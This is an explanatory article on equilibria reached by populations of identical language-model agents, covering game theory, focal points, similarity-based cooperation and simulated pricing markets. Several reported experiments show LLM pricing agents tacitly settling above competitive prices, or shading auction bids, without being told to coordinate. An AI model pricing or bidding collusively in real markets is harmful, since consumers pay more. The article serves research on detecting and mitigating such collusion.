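# Atypical equilibria in homogeneous populations of language-model agents

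## What counts as a homogeneous population, and what makes its outcome atypical?

A homogeneous population of language-model agents is a group in which every agent runs the same language model, usually with the same instructions. Such groups sometimes settle on outcomes that groups of people rarely reach in the same situation. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games: simulated markets, bargaining tasks and social dilemmas from game theory.

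In one of these markets, described in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the same model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, ran all four sellers. Each seller had a unit cost of 1.00 and set a price every round for 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions told them to maximize their own long-run profit but did not mention coordination. Every seller opened at 2.50. Within 10 to 15 rounds, all four were usually charging the same price to the cent, between 1.75 and 2.25. The competitive price in this market is 1.33, and a monopolist owning all four firms would charge 2.05. Lee ran the market 20 times, and in 17 runs the sellers captured at least 60 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

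### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text, computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, and repeats. An agent is a language model plus the software that feeds it information and carries out its decisions. In Lee's market, a fixed prompt gave the model the role of pricing manager of Firm A and listed the number of firms, the unit cost and the permitted prices. Each round, the software added a table of the last 20 rounds. The model replied with a price, a plan and an "insight", with the plan and insight limited to 40 words each. It got these two notes back in the next round, and they and the table were the agent's entire memory. The agents never saw the formula that linked prices to sales.

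Chance enters through a setting called the sampling temperature. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most probable word; at higher settings, less probable words come up more often. Lee's agents ran at 1.0, so two copies could read identical text and still answer differently. Some models rarely do. All 220 Claude sellers across Lee's markets opened at 2.50, and all 220 sellers running Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00. Sellers running OpenAI's GPT-5 nano opened at 1.87 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Four copies of GPT-5 nano are therefore just as homogeneous as four copies of Claude, yet they don't start out doing the same thing. (The chance that two agents in the same situation make the same choice is their match probability.)

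Copies of a model also share all of its training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers use much of the same public text, so rival companies' models have a good deal in common at this point. Then, in post-training, the developer uses human ratings, automated scores and worked examples to shape how the model follows instructions, what it refuses and how it reasons through a problem. Each company uses its own post-training methods and changes them from one model to the next.

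### Degrees of sameness

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, scaffolding (the surrounding software) and underlying model. A population is most homogeneous when its agents share both a model and a prompt. Lee's four Claude sellers differed in their firm's letter, in random sampling, and in the notes and profits they accumulated.

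Agents can also share a model but have different prompts or histories, and the wording of a prompt can greatly affect their behavior. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes pricing experiments with two prompts, neither of which told the sellers to collude. One emphasized long-run profitability, and the other mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but substantially further under the long-run prompt, sometimes past the monopoly price. Agents from two firms that license the same model but write their own prompts may therefore behave differently.

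Different models from one developer are homogeneous in an even looser sense, because a shared developer is weak evidence of shared behavior. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Anthropic's two budget Haiku models cooperated in 39 to 40 percent of their decisions, and its four frontier models in 69 to 72 percent. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent.

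The loosest kind of homogeneous population consists of models from different developers whose training text overlaps. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers. Their scores on coordination games all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Overlapping text evidently leaves models similar in some respects and very different in others.

A population is homogeneous if all its agents use the same model, even if their prompts or histories differ. It is mixed if it contains different models, even from the same family. In games, self-play means that a model plays against copies of itself, and cross-play means that it plays against a different model. Machine-learning researchers also use "self-play" for a training method in which a model improves by playing against itself, but self-play in the first sense doesn't require training.

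### The prisoner's dilemma and its many equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, specifies the players, the actions open to them, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
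|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by defecting.

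Repeating the game changes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry traces the game to an experiment in early 1950, in which two colleagues of the researchers Flood and Dresher played it one hundred times in a row. Suppose instead that the game has no known end, and that each player values a point in the next round at δ points now. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.

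Now let both players use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects today gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect forever. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting once (here 5 − 3) divided by the gap between the temptation and punishment payoffs (here 5 − 1). *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports thresholds of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three sets of payoffs in its laboratory experiment, and the same formula gives these values.

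All of this assumes that the players don't know which round is last. If they know that round ten is last, a defection there can't be punished, so both defect. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Affonso's prisoner's dilemma had ten rounds, announced in advance. Steady cooperation in that game departs from the textbook prediction, though the same play could be an equilibrium in an open-ended game.

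Even in the open-ended game, grim trigger is only one of many equilibria. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ. Sufficiently patient players could also take turns exploiting each other, for an average of about 2.5 each. Results known as folk theorems show that patient players can sustain nearly any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 1. We can therefore predict very little from the existence of an equilibrium that supports cooperation or high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory". It is more useful to ask which outcome a given population selects.

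People select equilibria unreliably. Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University undergraduates play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in 18 sessions. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in 15 of the sessions, and by the last game, opening-round cooperation had fallen below its starting level in eight of those and risen above it in seven. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pooled 2,415 subjects and found high cooperation only where it was robust to doubt about the other player. With the payoffs in the table, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect needs a δ of at least 0.6 before grim trigger becomes the better choice.

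Copies of one model might have less reason to doubt each other, but they won't necessarily pick the cooperative outcome. In an Anthropic experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy, and all defected at the same time. The outcome also depends on how the agents are deployed. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers kept prices high against their own kind when they posted a price every round based on raw market histories. They moved toward competitive prices when they instead worked from summaries of their own profits and periodically issued a range of prices with probabilities.

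### Three yardsticks for "atypical"

An outcome can be unusual compared with the theoretical prediction, the average human player, or the spread between human groups. An outcome that is unusual by one of these standards is often normal by another.

Calling a population "irrational" or "unusually cooperative" is meaningful only if the comparison is stated. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, theory predicts no cooperation, while the meta-analyses that Affonso cites put the human average at roughly 37 percent. A population of agents that always defects therefore matches the theory but is atypical compared with people, and the reverse is true of a population that cooperates 37 percent of the time.

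One problem with the human average is that actual groups can be far from it. Although the undergraduates above came from one university and played under fixed rules, their sessions drifted in opposite directions. Differences across cultures are larger. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, which reports behavioral experiments in 15 small-scale societies, found that the standard economic model failed in all of them and that behavior varied more between groups than earlier cross-cultural research had found. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, with 16 participant pools around the world. People in some pools punished only those who gave little, while people in others punished generous contributors just as much.

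A model population that differs from the human mean may still resemble some human group. An atypical equilibrium is a stable group outcome that groups of people in the same game reach rarely or much more slowly. Identifying one therefore requires the most demanding comparison, which is with the spread of outcomes across human groups. Many agent experiments lack the data for this. Lee's market had competitive and monopoly benchmarks but no human sellers, so its results alone show that the Claude sellers priced above the competitive level, but not whether four people would have done the same.

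### Stable outcomes that are not equilibria

That definition uses "equilibrium" loosely. An outcome is stable if nobody changes what they are doing. It is a Nash equilibrium only if nobody would gain by changing, and an outcome can easily be one without being the other.

In 4 of 20 runs, all four of Lee's Gemini sellers froze at their opening price of 3.00. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave. But each firm was earning about 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit of 0.08. Lee's demand formula implies that a single seller cutting to 2.00 would have made about 0.49 that round, roughly fourteen times as much. If the other three had matched the cut a round later, each seller would have earned 0.20, nearly six times what it earned at 3.00. Even a collapse to the competitive price would have left everyone better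 off. Only a price war well below that level could have made the cut a mistake, and Gemini sellers were not prone to price wars. After round 30, across all of Lee's markets, they answered a rival's fresh undercut with a cut of their own 22 percent of the time.

Calculations like this need the demand formula and a guess about how rivals would react. A deviation test replaces the guess with an experiment that changes one agent's action and measures whether that agent gains. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and let both versions continue with the same random draws. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original. The deviator's gain or loss is the difference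 between its profits in the two versions over several rounds. Tran and Yu also account for the fact that a seller with no interest in punishing anyone would still follow a cut part of the way, because a lower price is now more profitable for it.

Tran and Yu applied the test to pairs of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model that they had trained further against scripted rivals. In two of the pairs, each seller charged twice its cost and profits were about one and a half times the competitive level, but the sellers reacted differently to a 10 percent price cut. One pair had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and neither seller reacted to the cut, which was profitable. The other had trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut it. When one seller in that pair cut its price, the other matched the cut in full, making it unprofitable. Only four of nine training runs of this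 second kind produced sellers that made such a cut unprofitable. Even in the pair that matched the 10 percent cut, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable, so they conclude that the pair "is not an equilibrium".

Whether a deviation is profitable can depend on its size and length. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) studies Q-learning sellers, which are simple trial-and-error programs, not language models. The standard one-round price cut was not profitable against them, but the best longer plan raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, and only 124 of 2,048 sellers were already playing their best response. The paper calls the high prices "merely undisturbed". A test that finds no profitable deviation rules out only the deviations tested, although finding one proves that the outcome is not an equilibrium.

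## Why would identical agents coordinate?

A game with many equilibria doesn't determine which one a group will reach. Agents that can't communicate have to choose separately, but running the same model could help them coordinate in several ways. The same option may stand out to every copy, each copy may reason that a partner built like itself will choose as it does, or all the copies may have inherited the same bias from a shared source. Any of these could also make players do worse in a game that rewards them for choosing differently.

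### Shared focal points

Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries. People do better because they converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100 (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*). The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Players choose it because it stands out and they expect others to notice the same thing, even though its payoff is no higher than any other option's.

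Copies of a model can match without expecting anything of each other. If a model picks option *i* with probability pᵢ, and two copies choose independently, their match probability is

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

With ten equally likely options, the probability that two copies choosing independently will match is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If the model instead picks one option 90 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the probability rises to about 0.811, of which the favorite contributes 0.9² = 0.81. Anything that narrows a model's range of answers, as some kinds of training do, therefore makes its copies match more often, even if nobody meant them to coordinate.

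A strong favorite helps two players coordinate only if they share it. If two different models each choose their favorite 90 percent of the time but have different favorites, they match about 2 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

Aharon and colleagues estimated match probabilities from samples of answers. If *m* of *n* answers are a given option, the probability that two answers drawn at random are both that option is m(m − 1)/[n(n − 1)], and the estimate is the sum of these probabilities over all options. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants simply picked an answer, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to coordinate. The main comparison used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, with 90 runs per question and the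 options in varying orders.

The models matched more often than people when the instruction was only to pick an answer. Their advantage shrank when the instruction was to guess or coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people clearly did better. Much of the models' agreement was therefore present even when they had no reason to agree. People's answers varied more at first and matched more often when matching mattered. Models from the same family matched substantially more often than models in the full comparison, because their answers were less varied.

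More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list. Two copies that see the same list can coordinate this way, but these lists were in random order, so the first option could be a different answer each time. This kind of focal point depends on how the software presents the choice.

Shared defaults are only part of why agents make matching choices, because models also respond to incentives to some extent. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues distinguish the similarity that agents show by default from the similarity they add or remove in response to payoffs. Their language models started out highly similar and, like the human subjects, became more or less similar depending on the incentives.

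### Reasoning from similarity

A focal point can help players settle on the same choice among several equally good options, but it can't by itself explain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever its partner does. Similarity between the players might explain it, if a player treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's.

Return to the earlier payoffs: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Suppose that whichever action you take, your partner takes the same one with probability *q*. Then your expected payoffs are

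cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q > 5/7, or about 0.71. At q = 0.9, a cooperator's expected payoff is 2.7 and a defector's is 1.4.

The probability *q* is conditional on your own choice, so it can differ from the overall match probability. Two copies that each cooperate 90 percent of the time, independently, match 82 percent of the time, which is above 5/7. But a copy that defects still faces a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time, so defecting has an expected payoff of 4.6, against 2.7 for cooperating. For cooperating to have the higher expected payoff, the partner's choice has to vary with yours, or you have to be unsure what agents like you tend to do, so that your own choice is evidence of that tendency.

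In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) called the full version of this reasoning superrationality. If all the players are perfectly rational, and all know this, they should all reach the same answer to a symmetric problem. They can therefore ignore the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than mutual defection, so they cooperate.

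The standard objection to cooperating is that your choice doesn't change your partner's, so defecting earns you more whatever your partner does. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it recommends defection at every value of *q*. Evidential decision theory also considers what an action indicates, so it can recommend cooperation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) supports the causal theory's answer for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither player knows much about how the other decides. Copies of one model could know a great deal about that. A strict causal reasoner would still defect against an exact copy, but the premise that players decide independently is much harder to defend when the same weights produce both decisions.

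Cooperation is also possible without settling this dispute. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each player submits a policy, such as a computer program. Each policy receives a number measuring how different the two submissions are, then chooses an action. If both players submit "cooperate if the difference is zero, otherwise defect", each gets 3. A player who submits anything else makes the difference positive, so the other player's policy defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because changing your policy changes what the other policy does. However, the players need a trustworthy measure of difference, which the model takes as given.

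Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They put nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and instructed them to maximize their own points. Each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected; if only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. The prompt described the other agent's decision-making as X percent similar to the model's own, with X varied from 0 to 100. They collected ten responses per setting.

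When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. Two copies of such a model almost always both defect, so each does worse than if both had cooperated.

When similarity was mentioned, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and in its written reasoning it tended to describe the other agent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Lee's pricing experiment, cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never at the highest similarity levels.

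The 5/7 calculation assumes that a partner who doesn't match you does the opposite. In their reasoning, these models more often assumed that a partner who doesn't share their conclusion simply defects. With these payoffs, cooperating requires a score above 75 percent under the first assumption and above 50 percent under the second. The thresholds between 60 and 80 percent don't clearly favor either, but a variation of the experiment favors the second. When the researchers raised the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner by 3 or 7 points, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated nearly always from scores of 10 to 30 percent. The first assumption would still require a score above 55 percent, while the second lowers the threshold to 20 percent or less.

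The word "similar" can induce cooperation even when it provides no evidence about the partner. In one condition, the prompt attributed the similarity score to a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized such a score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

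The experiment shows that most of these models can reason from similarity but rarely do so unprompted. That might change, because in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favorably. Agents also may not need to be given a similarity score. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can infer similarity themselves from the history of play.

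### One model advising both sellers

Coordination doesn't require any agent to think about its partner. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, give a mathematical model of two sellers who take pricing advice from the same language model and always follow it. The theory involves no experiments with actual language models. Each seller charges a high or a low price, and a parameter *r* between 1 and 2 sets how profitable the high price is. With r = 1.5, the profits are:

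| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Charge low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, charging the low price earns 0.5 more.

In each round the shared model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which the sellers can't see. The propensity parameter θ is the probability of the high-price mode. Each seller gets a recommendation that matches the mode with probability ρ, the output fidelity, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Errors are independent across the two sellers. At ρ = 0.5 the recommendations are coin flips, and at ρ = 1 both sellers always get the same recommendation. Lowering the sampling temperature raises ρ, and so does following the recommendations more faithfully, because a seller who sometimes overrides them adds noise.

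The developer periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. θ rises if sellers who got the high recommendation earned more on average than those who got the low one, and falls otherwise. With θ starting at 0.5, the averages are as follows.

| Output fidelity ρ | Chance that both sellers get the same advice | Average profit after "high" | Average profit after "low" | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
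| 0.70 | 0.58 | 2.37 | 2.63 | falls |
| 0.789 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 2.50 | none |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.62 | 2.38 | rises |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | rises |

With noisy advice, a seller who gets the high recommendation often faces a rival who got the low one and undercuts it. With reliable advice the two usually go high together. The critical value of ρ is

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2,

or about 0.789 for r = 1.5. Below it, θ falls to zero from any starting point and the sellers end up competing. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. At ρ = 0.85, a model that starts below θ = 0.154 drifts to competitive pricing, and one that starts above it settles at θ = 0.846, where each seller charges the high price about 74 percent of the time. It doesn't climb all the way to 1 because low recommendations are by then mostly errors, and a seller who gets one usually undercuts a high-priced rival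 and does very well. Only at ρ = 1 does θ go to 1 from every starting point in between.

The same *q* calculation gives the threshold. With these payoffs, charging the high price has the higher conditional payoff when q > 1/r, or 2/3. At θ = 0.5, that is exactly the chance of matching advice at which ρ reaches its critical value. No seller reasons about similarity here, but the retraining rule compares what sellers earned after each recommendation, so it credits the high price with earnings that depend on the rival also charging it. High prices last because the sellers don't check whether they would earn more by ignoring a high recommendation and undercutting, which would still make them 0.5 more that round.

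Retraining less often makes the high-price outcome more likely when θ starts above the lower threshold, because each update then averages over more rounds. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size (the number of rounds per update), with ρ = 0.85 and θ starting at 0.5. Prices ended high in 15 percent of runs with a batch size of one, 70 percent with four, 95 percent with 16 and 100 percent with 64. They argue that real batches are large because developers release major updates every 6 to 12 months.

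The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both sellers share the same mode in each round. If each seller's query drew its own mode, one seller's recommendation would not help predict the other's, and the low price would do better by 0.5 on average at any θ. Two sellers who query a real model separately do draw separate random samples, so something else, such as the same market news in both prompts, would have to make their answers move together. The sellers in the theory also have no price history, whereas language-model sellers in experiments usually do. Finally, the theory requires the developer to learn, directly or indirectly, how profitable the advice was.

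The June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, draws the policy implication that using several AI providers, adding noise or following the AI's advice less closely makes the market more competitive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) complicates the case for using several providers, because in its experiments with unequal sellers, smaller models followed a larger model's high price. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) support the broader point about correlation with a separate theory that doesn't depend on language models. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, they found that consumers do worse as firms' pricing algorithms become more correlated.

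### When players need to differ

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) shows how sameness can cause failure, using the example of two identical robots midway between two charging bays that each hold one robot. If both follow the same deterministic rule, they go to the same bay every time. If each instead goes left with probability *p*, independently of the other, they end up in different bays with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. With a 90 percent preference for the left bay, they succeed 18 percent of the time. The probability of success here is 1 minus the probability that the robots match, so the strong shared preference that helped agents coordinate on focal points makes these robots more likely to fail.

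The loss from matching choices grows with the size of the group. Suppose ten delivery agents each choose between two roads, and a trip takes 10 minutes plus 2 minutes for every agent on the road. If they split five and five, each trip takes 20 minutes. If they choose independently and any two agents match with probability *m*, each agent shares its road with 9*m* others on average, so its average trip takes 10 + 2(1 + 9*m*) = 12 + 18*m* minutes.

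| How the agents choose | Match probability | Expected trip |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed five–five split | – | 20 minutes |
| Fair coin each | 0.50 | 21 minutes |
| 90 percent favor one road | 0.82 | 26.8 minutes |
| All take the same road | 1.00 | 30 minutes |

When all ten agents are on one road, an agent that switched alone would need only 12 minutes, so the jam isn't an equilibrium. But copies that all see the same jam and respond the same way will all switch, so the jam moves to the other road.

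*The Coordination Gap* (2026) traces congestion games, such as the road example, to Rosenthal, who proved in 1973 that they always have an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomize. Here that equilibrium is the five–five split, which identical agents have trouble reaching because some of them must take each road. People do reasonably well in the related market-entry game, in which too many entrants wipe out the profits. A 1998 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues found total entry near the efficient level, though individual choices were hard to predict. In a game of shared limited capacity, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language models coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs.

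Learning may not help identical agents coordinate either. *The Symmetry Trap*, an ICML 2026 paper, proves that learners with identical starting points in symmetric games of this kind stay identical and converge to the equilibrium in which they all randomize in the same way. The robots would then fail half the time. The paper also derives a level of diversity below which learners remain stuck at this equilibrium.

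*Theory of Scene* (2026) tested language models on a simplified version of the problem, in which agents only choose targets. When two agents with the same model needed different targets, they completed no episodes at temperature zero. Publicly labeling one the leader and the other the follower didn't fix this. Raising the temperature led them to choose different targets on some steps, but made them worse at choosing the same target when the task required it. Predicting the partner didn't solve the problem, because an agent that imagines what its copy will do repeats its own reasoning.

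*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same contrast across roughly 53,000 games. Copies of a model tended to converge on the same focal action, which helped them in coordination games, stag hunts and public goods games. In games that reward different choices, they were more likely to make the same choice than different ones. Knowing that they were identical could make this worse, since it gave them no way to decide who should do what. To choose differently, copies need some difference between them, such as an assigned number, and a rule for acting on it, such as agent 1 taking the left bay and agent 2 taking the right.

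### Telling the explanations apart

If copies of an agent share a default, they should agree even without a reward for matching. An experimenter can test this by asking copies to pick an option, then shuffling or renaming the options to see whether they still agree. Rewarding the agents for choosing differently is a more revealing test, because an agent acting purely on its default would choose as before. Ballestero and colleagues included games of this kind.

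Reasoning from similarity depends on what an agent believes about its partner, so researchers can test for it by changing only how they describe the partner. An agent that reasons this way should defect against a real copy described as very different, and cooperate with an unrelated model described as nearly identical. Its behavior should also change with the payoffs, as it did for several models in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues. The test requires a game that the agents play only once, because fear of retaliation can also sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

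If a shared adviser is responsible for the coordination, the sellers' beliefs about each other shouldn't matter. Their prices should rise and fall together even when neither has seen the other's prices, and adding independent noise to each seller's advice should lower prices over successive rounds of retraining. Keeping the model's weights fixed would stop any drift that comes from retraining on the sellers' results.

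Lee's market helps separate some of these explanations. The Claude sellers all chose the same opening price before seeing any rival's price, which points to a shared default. Their later convergence on a lower common price is harder to interpret, because by then every seller was reading the others' prices each round. A shared way of responding to the price table, a belief that rivals would respond alike and a fear of price cuts could all have contributed. Retraining played no part, since the model stayed the same throughout.

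## Do identical pricing agents settle above the competitive price?

In simulated markets, identical pricing agents often settle above the competitive price, even when they can't communicate and nobody has told them to coordinate. How far prices rise depends on the model, the prompt and what each seller can see. In at least one experiment, prices eventually fell back to the competitive level. Most of these experiments use the same market or a close variant of it.

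### The standard pricing game

In a Bertrand market, sellers compete by choosing prices. The standard version has two sellers with similar products, each costing 1 per unit to make. In each of hundreds of rounds, both sellers set a price at the same time, a formula determines how many customers each gets, and each seller then sees both prices and its own sales and profit.

The formula, known as logit demand, gives seller 1 the following share of the customers:

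s₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 2 is the quality of the products, and the 1 at the end is the appeal of buying nothing. The 0.25 controls how strongly customers react to prices. If it were lower, a small price cut would win over more of them. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × s₁.

A higher price earns more per sale but drives some customers away. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* derives the price that balances the two, p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s). When both sellers follow this rule, each charges about 1.473, serves 47 percent of the customers and earns 0.223. This is the competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist that owned both products would lose less by raising a price, because some of the customers who left one product would buy the other. Its rule is p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s),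 which gives a price of 1.925 and a profit of 0.337 on each product. (With four sellers, the same reasoning gives the 1.33 and 2.05 of Lee's market.)

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The last row shows the most profitable one-round price cut against a rival that charges the monopoly price. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sellers do well at the high price, but either can do better by undercutting for one round. If a cut led to competitive prices forever after, the threshold formula from the prisoner's dilemma would give (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4. High prices can therefore be an equilibrium among sellers who value profit in the next round at least 0.4 times as much as profit now.

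Researchers usually report results on a scale called the collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit (0.2229) and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit (0.3375). If sellers earn 0.30 on average, the index is (0.30 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.67.

Some papers, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, use prices instead of profits in the formula, and the two versions can differ a lot. Two sellers who both charge 1.73 score 0.57 on prices but 0.78 on profits, because profits change little near the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charge 2.40 score about 2 on prices, but they earn less than they would by competing.

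### From simple learning programs to GPT-4

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) used this market to show that pairs of simple Q-learning programs can, with enough training, learn by themselves to charge more than the competitive price. Each program estimates how much long-run profit each price will bring in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate after seeing the result. The trained programs also appeared to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other charged less for several rounds and then gradually returned to the old level.

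Q-learning sellers need long and costly training in the market itself, and competitors can exploit them. A language model is already trained and needs only a prompt. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore replaced the Q-learning programs with language models. They collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024, so the central results come from a model that is now several generations old.

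They first tested five models as monopolists, reasoning that a model that can't find a good price without competition won't reveal much about competition. GPT-4 settled at the best price in all three of its runs, while Claude 2.1, Claude Instant, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat 13B never did.

Two copies of GPT-4 then played the market in runs of 300 rounds. In each round, each copy saw the last 100 rounds and the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous round. Neither was told that its competitor was a computer program, let alone another copy of GPT-4, so reasoning from similarity is unlikely to explain the prices they set.

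The sellers got either the profit prompt, which warned against undermining profitability, or the undercutting prompt, which mentioned that lower prices increase sales. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each prompt and averaged the last 50 rounds.

With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 0.286, a collusion index of about 0.55. The profit prompt led to even higher prices, and profits came close to the monopoly level. GPT-4 sellers with either prompt answered yes in all 20 samples when the researchers later asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting prompt did not work by teaching the model something new.

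The result held under several changes to the market, including random shifts in demand and a quality advantage for one seller. When the two copies had different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less than the other and earned more.

Something similar happened in auctions where two copies of GPT-4 bid repeatedly for an item that both valued at *v*. The highest bidder won and paid their bid. Competition should push both bids up to *v* and leave no profit. A prompt that stressed the advantages of low bids led to bids well below *v* and an average profit of 0.115*v*. With a prompt that stressed winning, the average profit was only 0.006*v*.

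### Do the sellers punish price cuts?

High prices can last if each seller expects that cutting its price would start a price war. Fish and colleagues looked for this expectation in the sellers' written plans, where only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each of the 239 as a list of numbers, then checked whether it was closer to sentences about avoiding a price war or about starting one. By this measure, 221 were about avoiding one, and about 60 percent of those came from sellers with the profit prompt.

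A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, so the researchers also tested whether changing a seller's notes would change its prices. They returned each market to a round between the 2nd and the 13th and replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then chose a substantially higher price than it had originally. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038 on average. The content of the notes therefore affects prices, at least in early rounds. But the original plans contained so few sentences about price wars that avoiding them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

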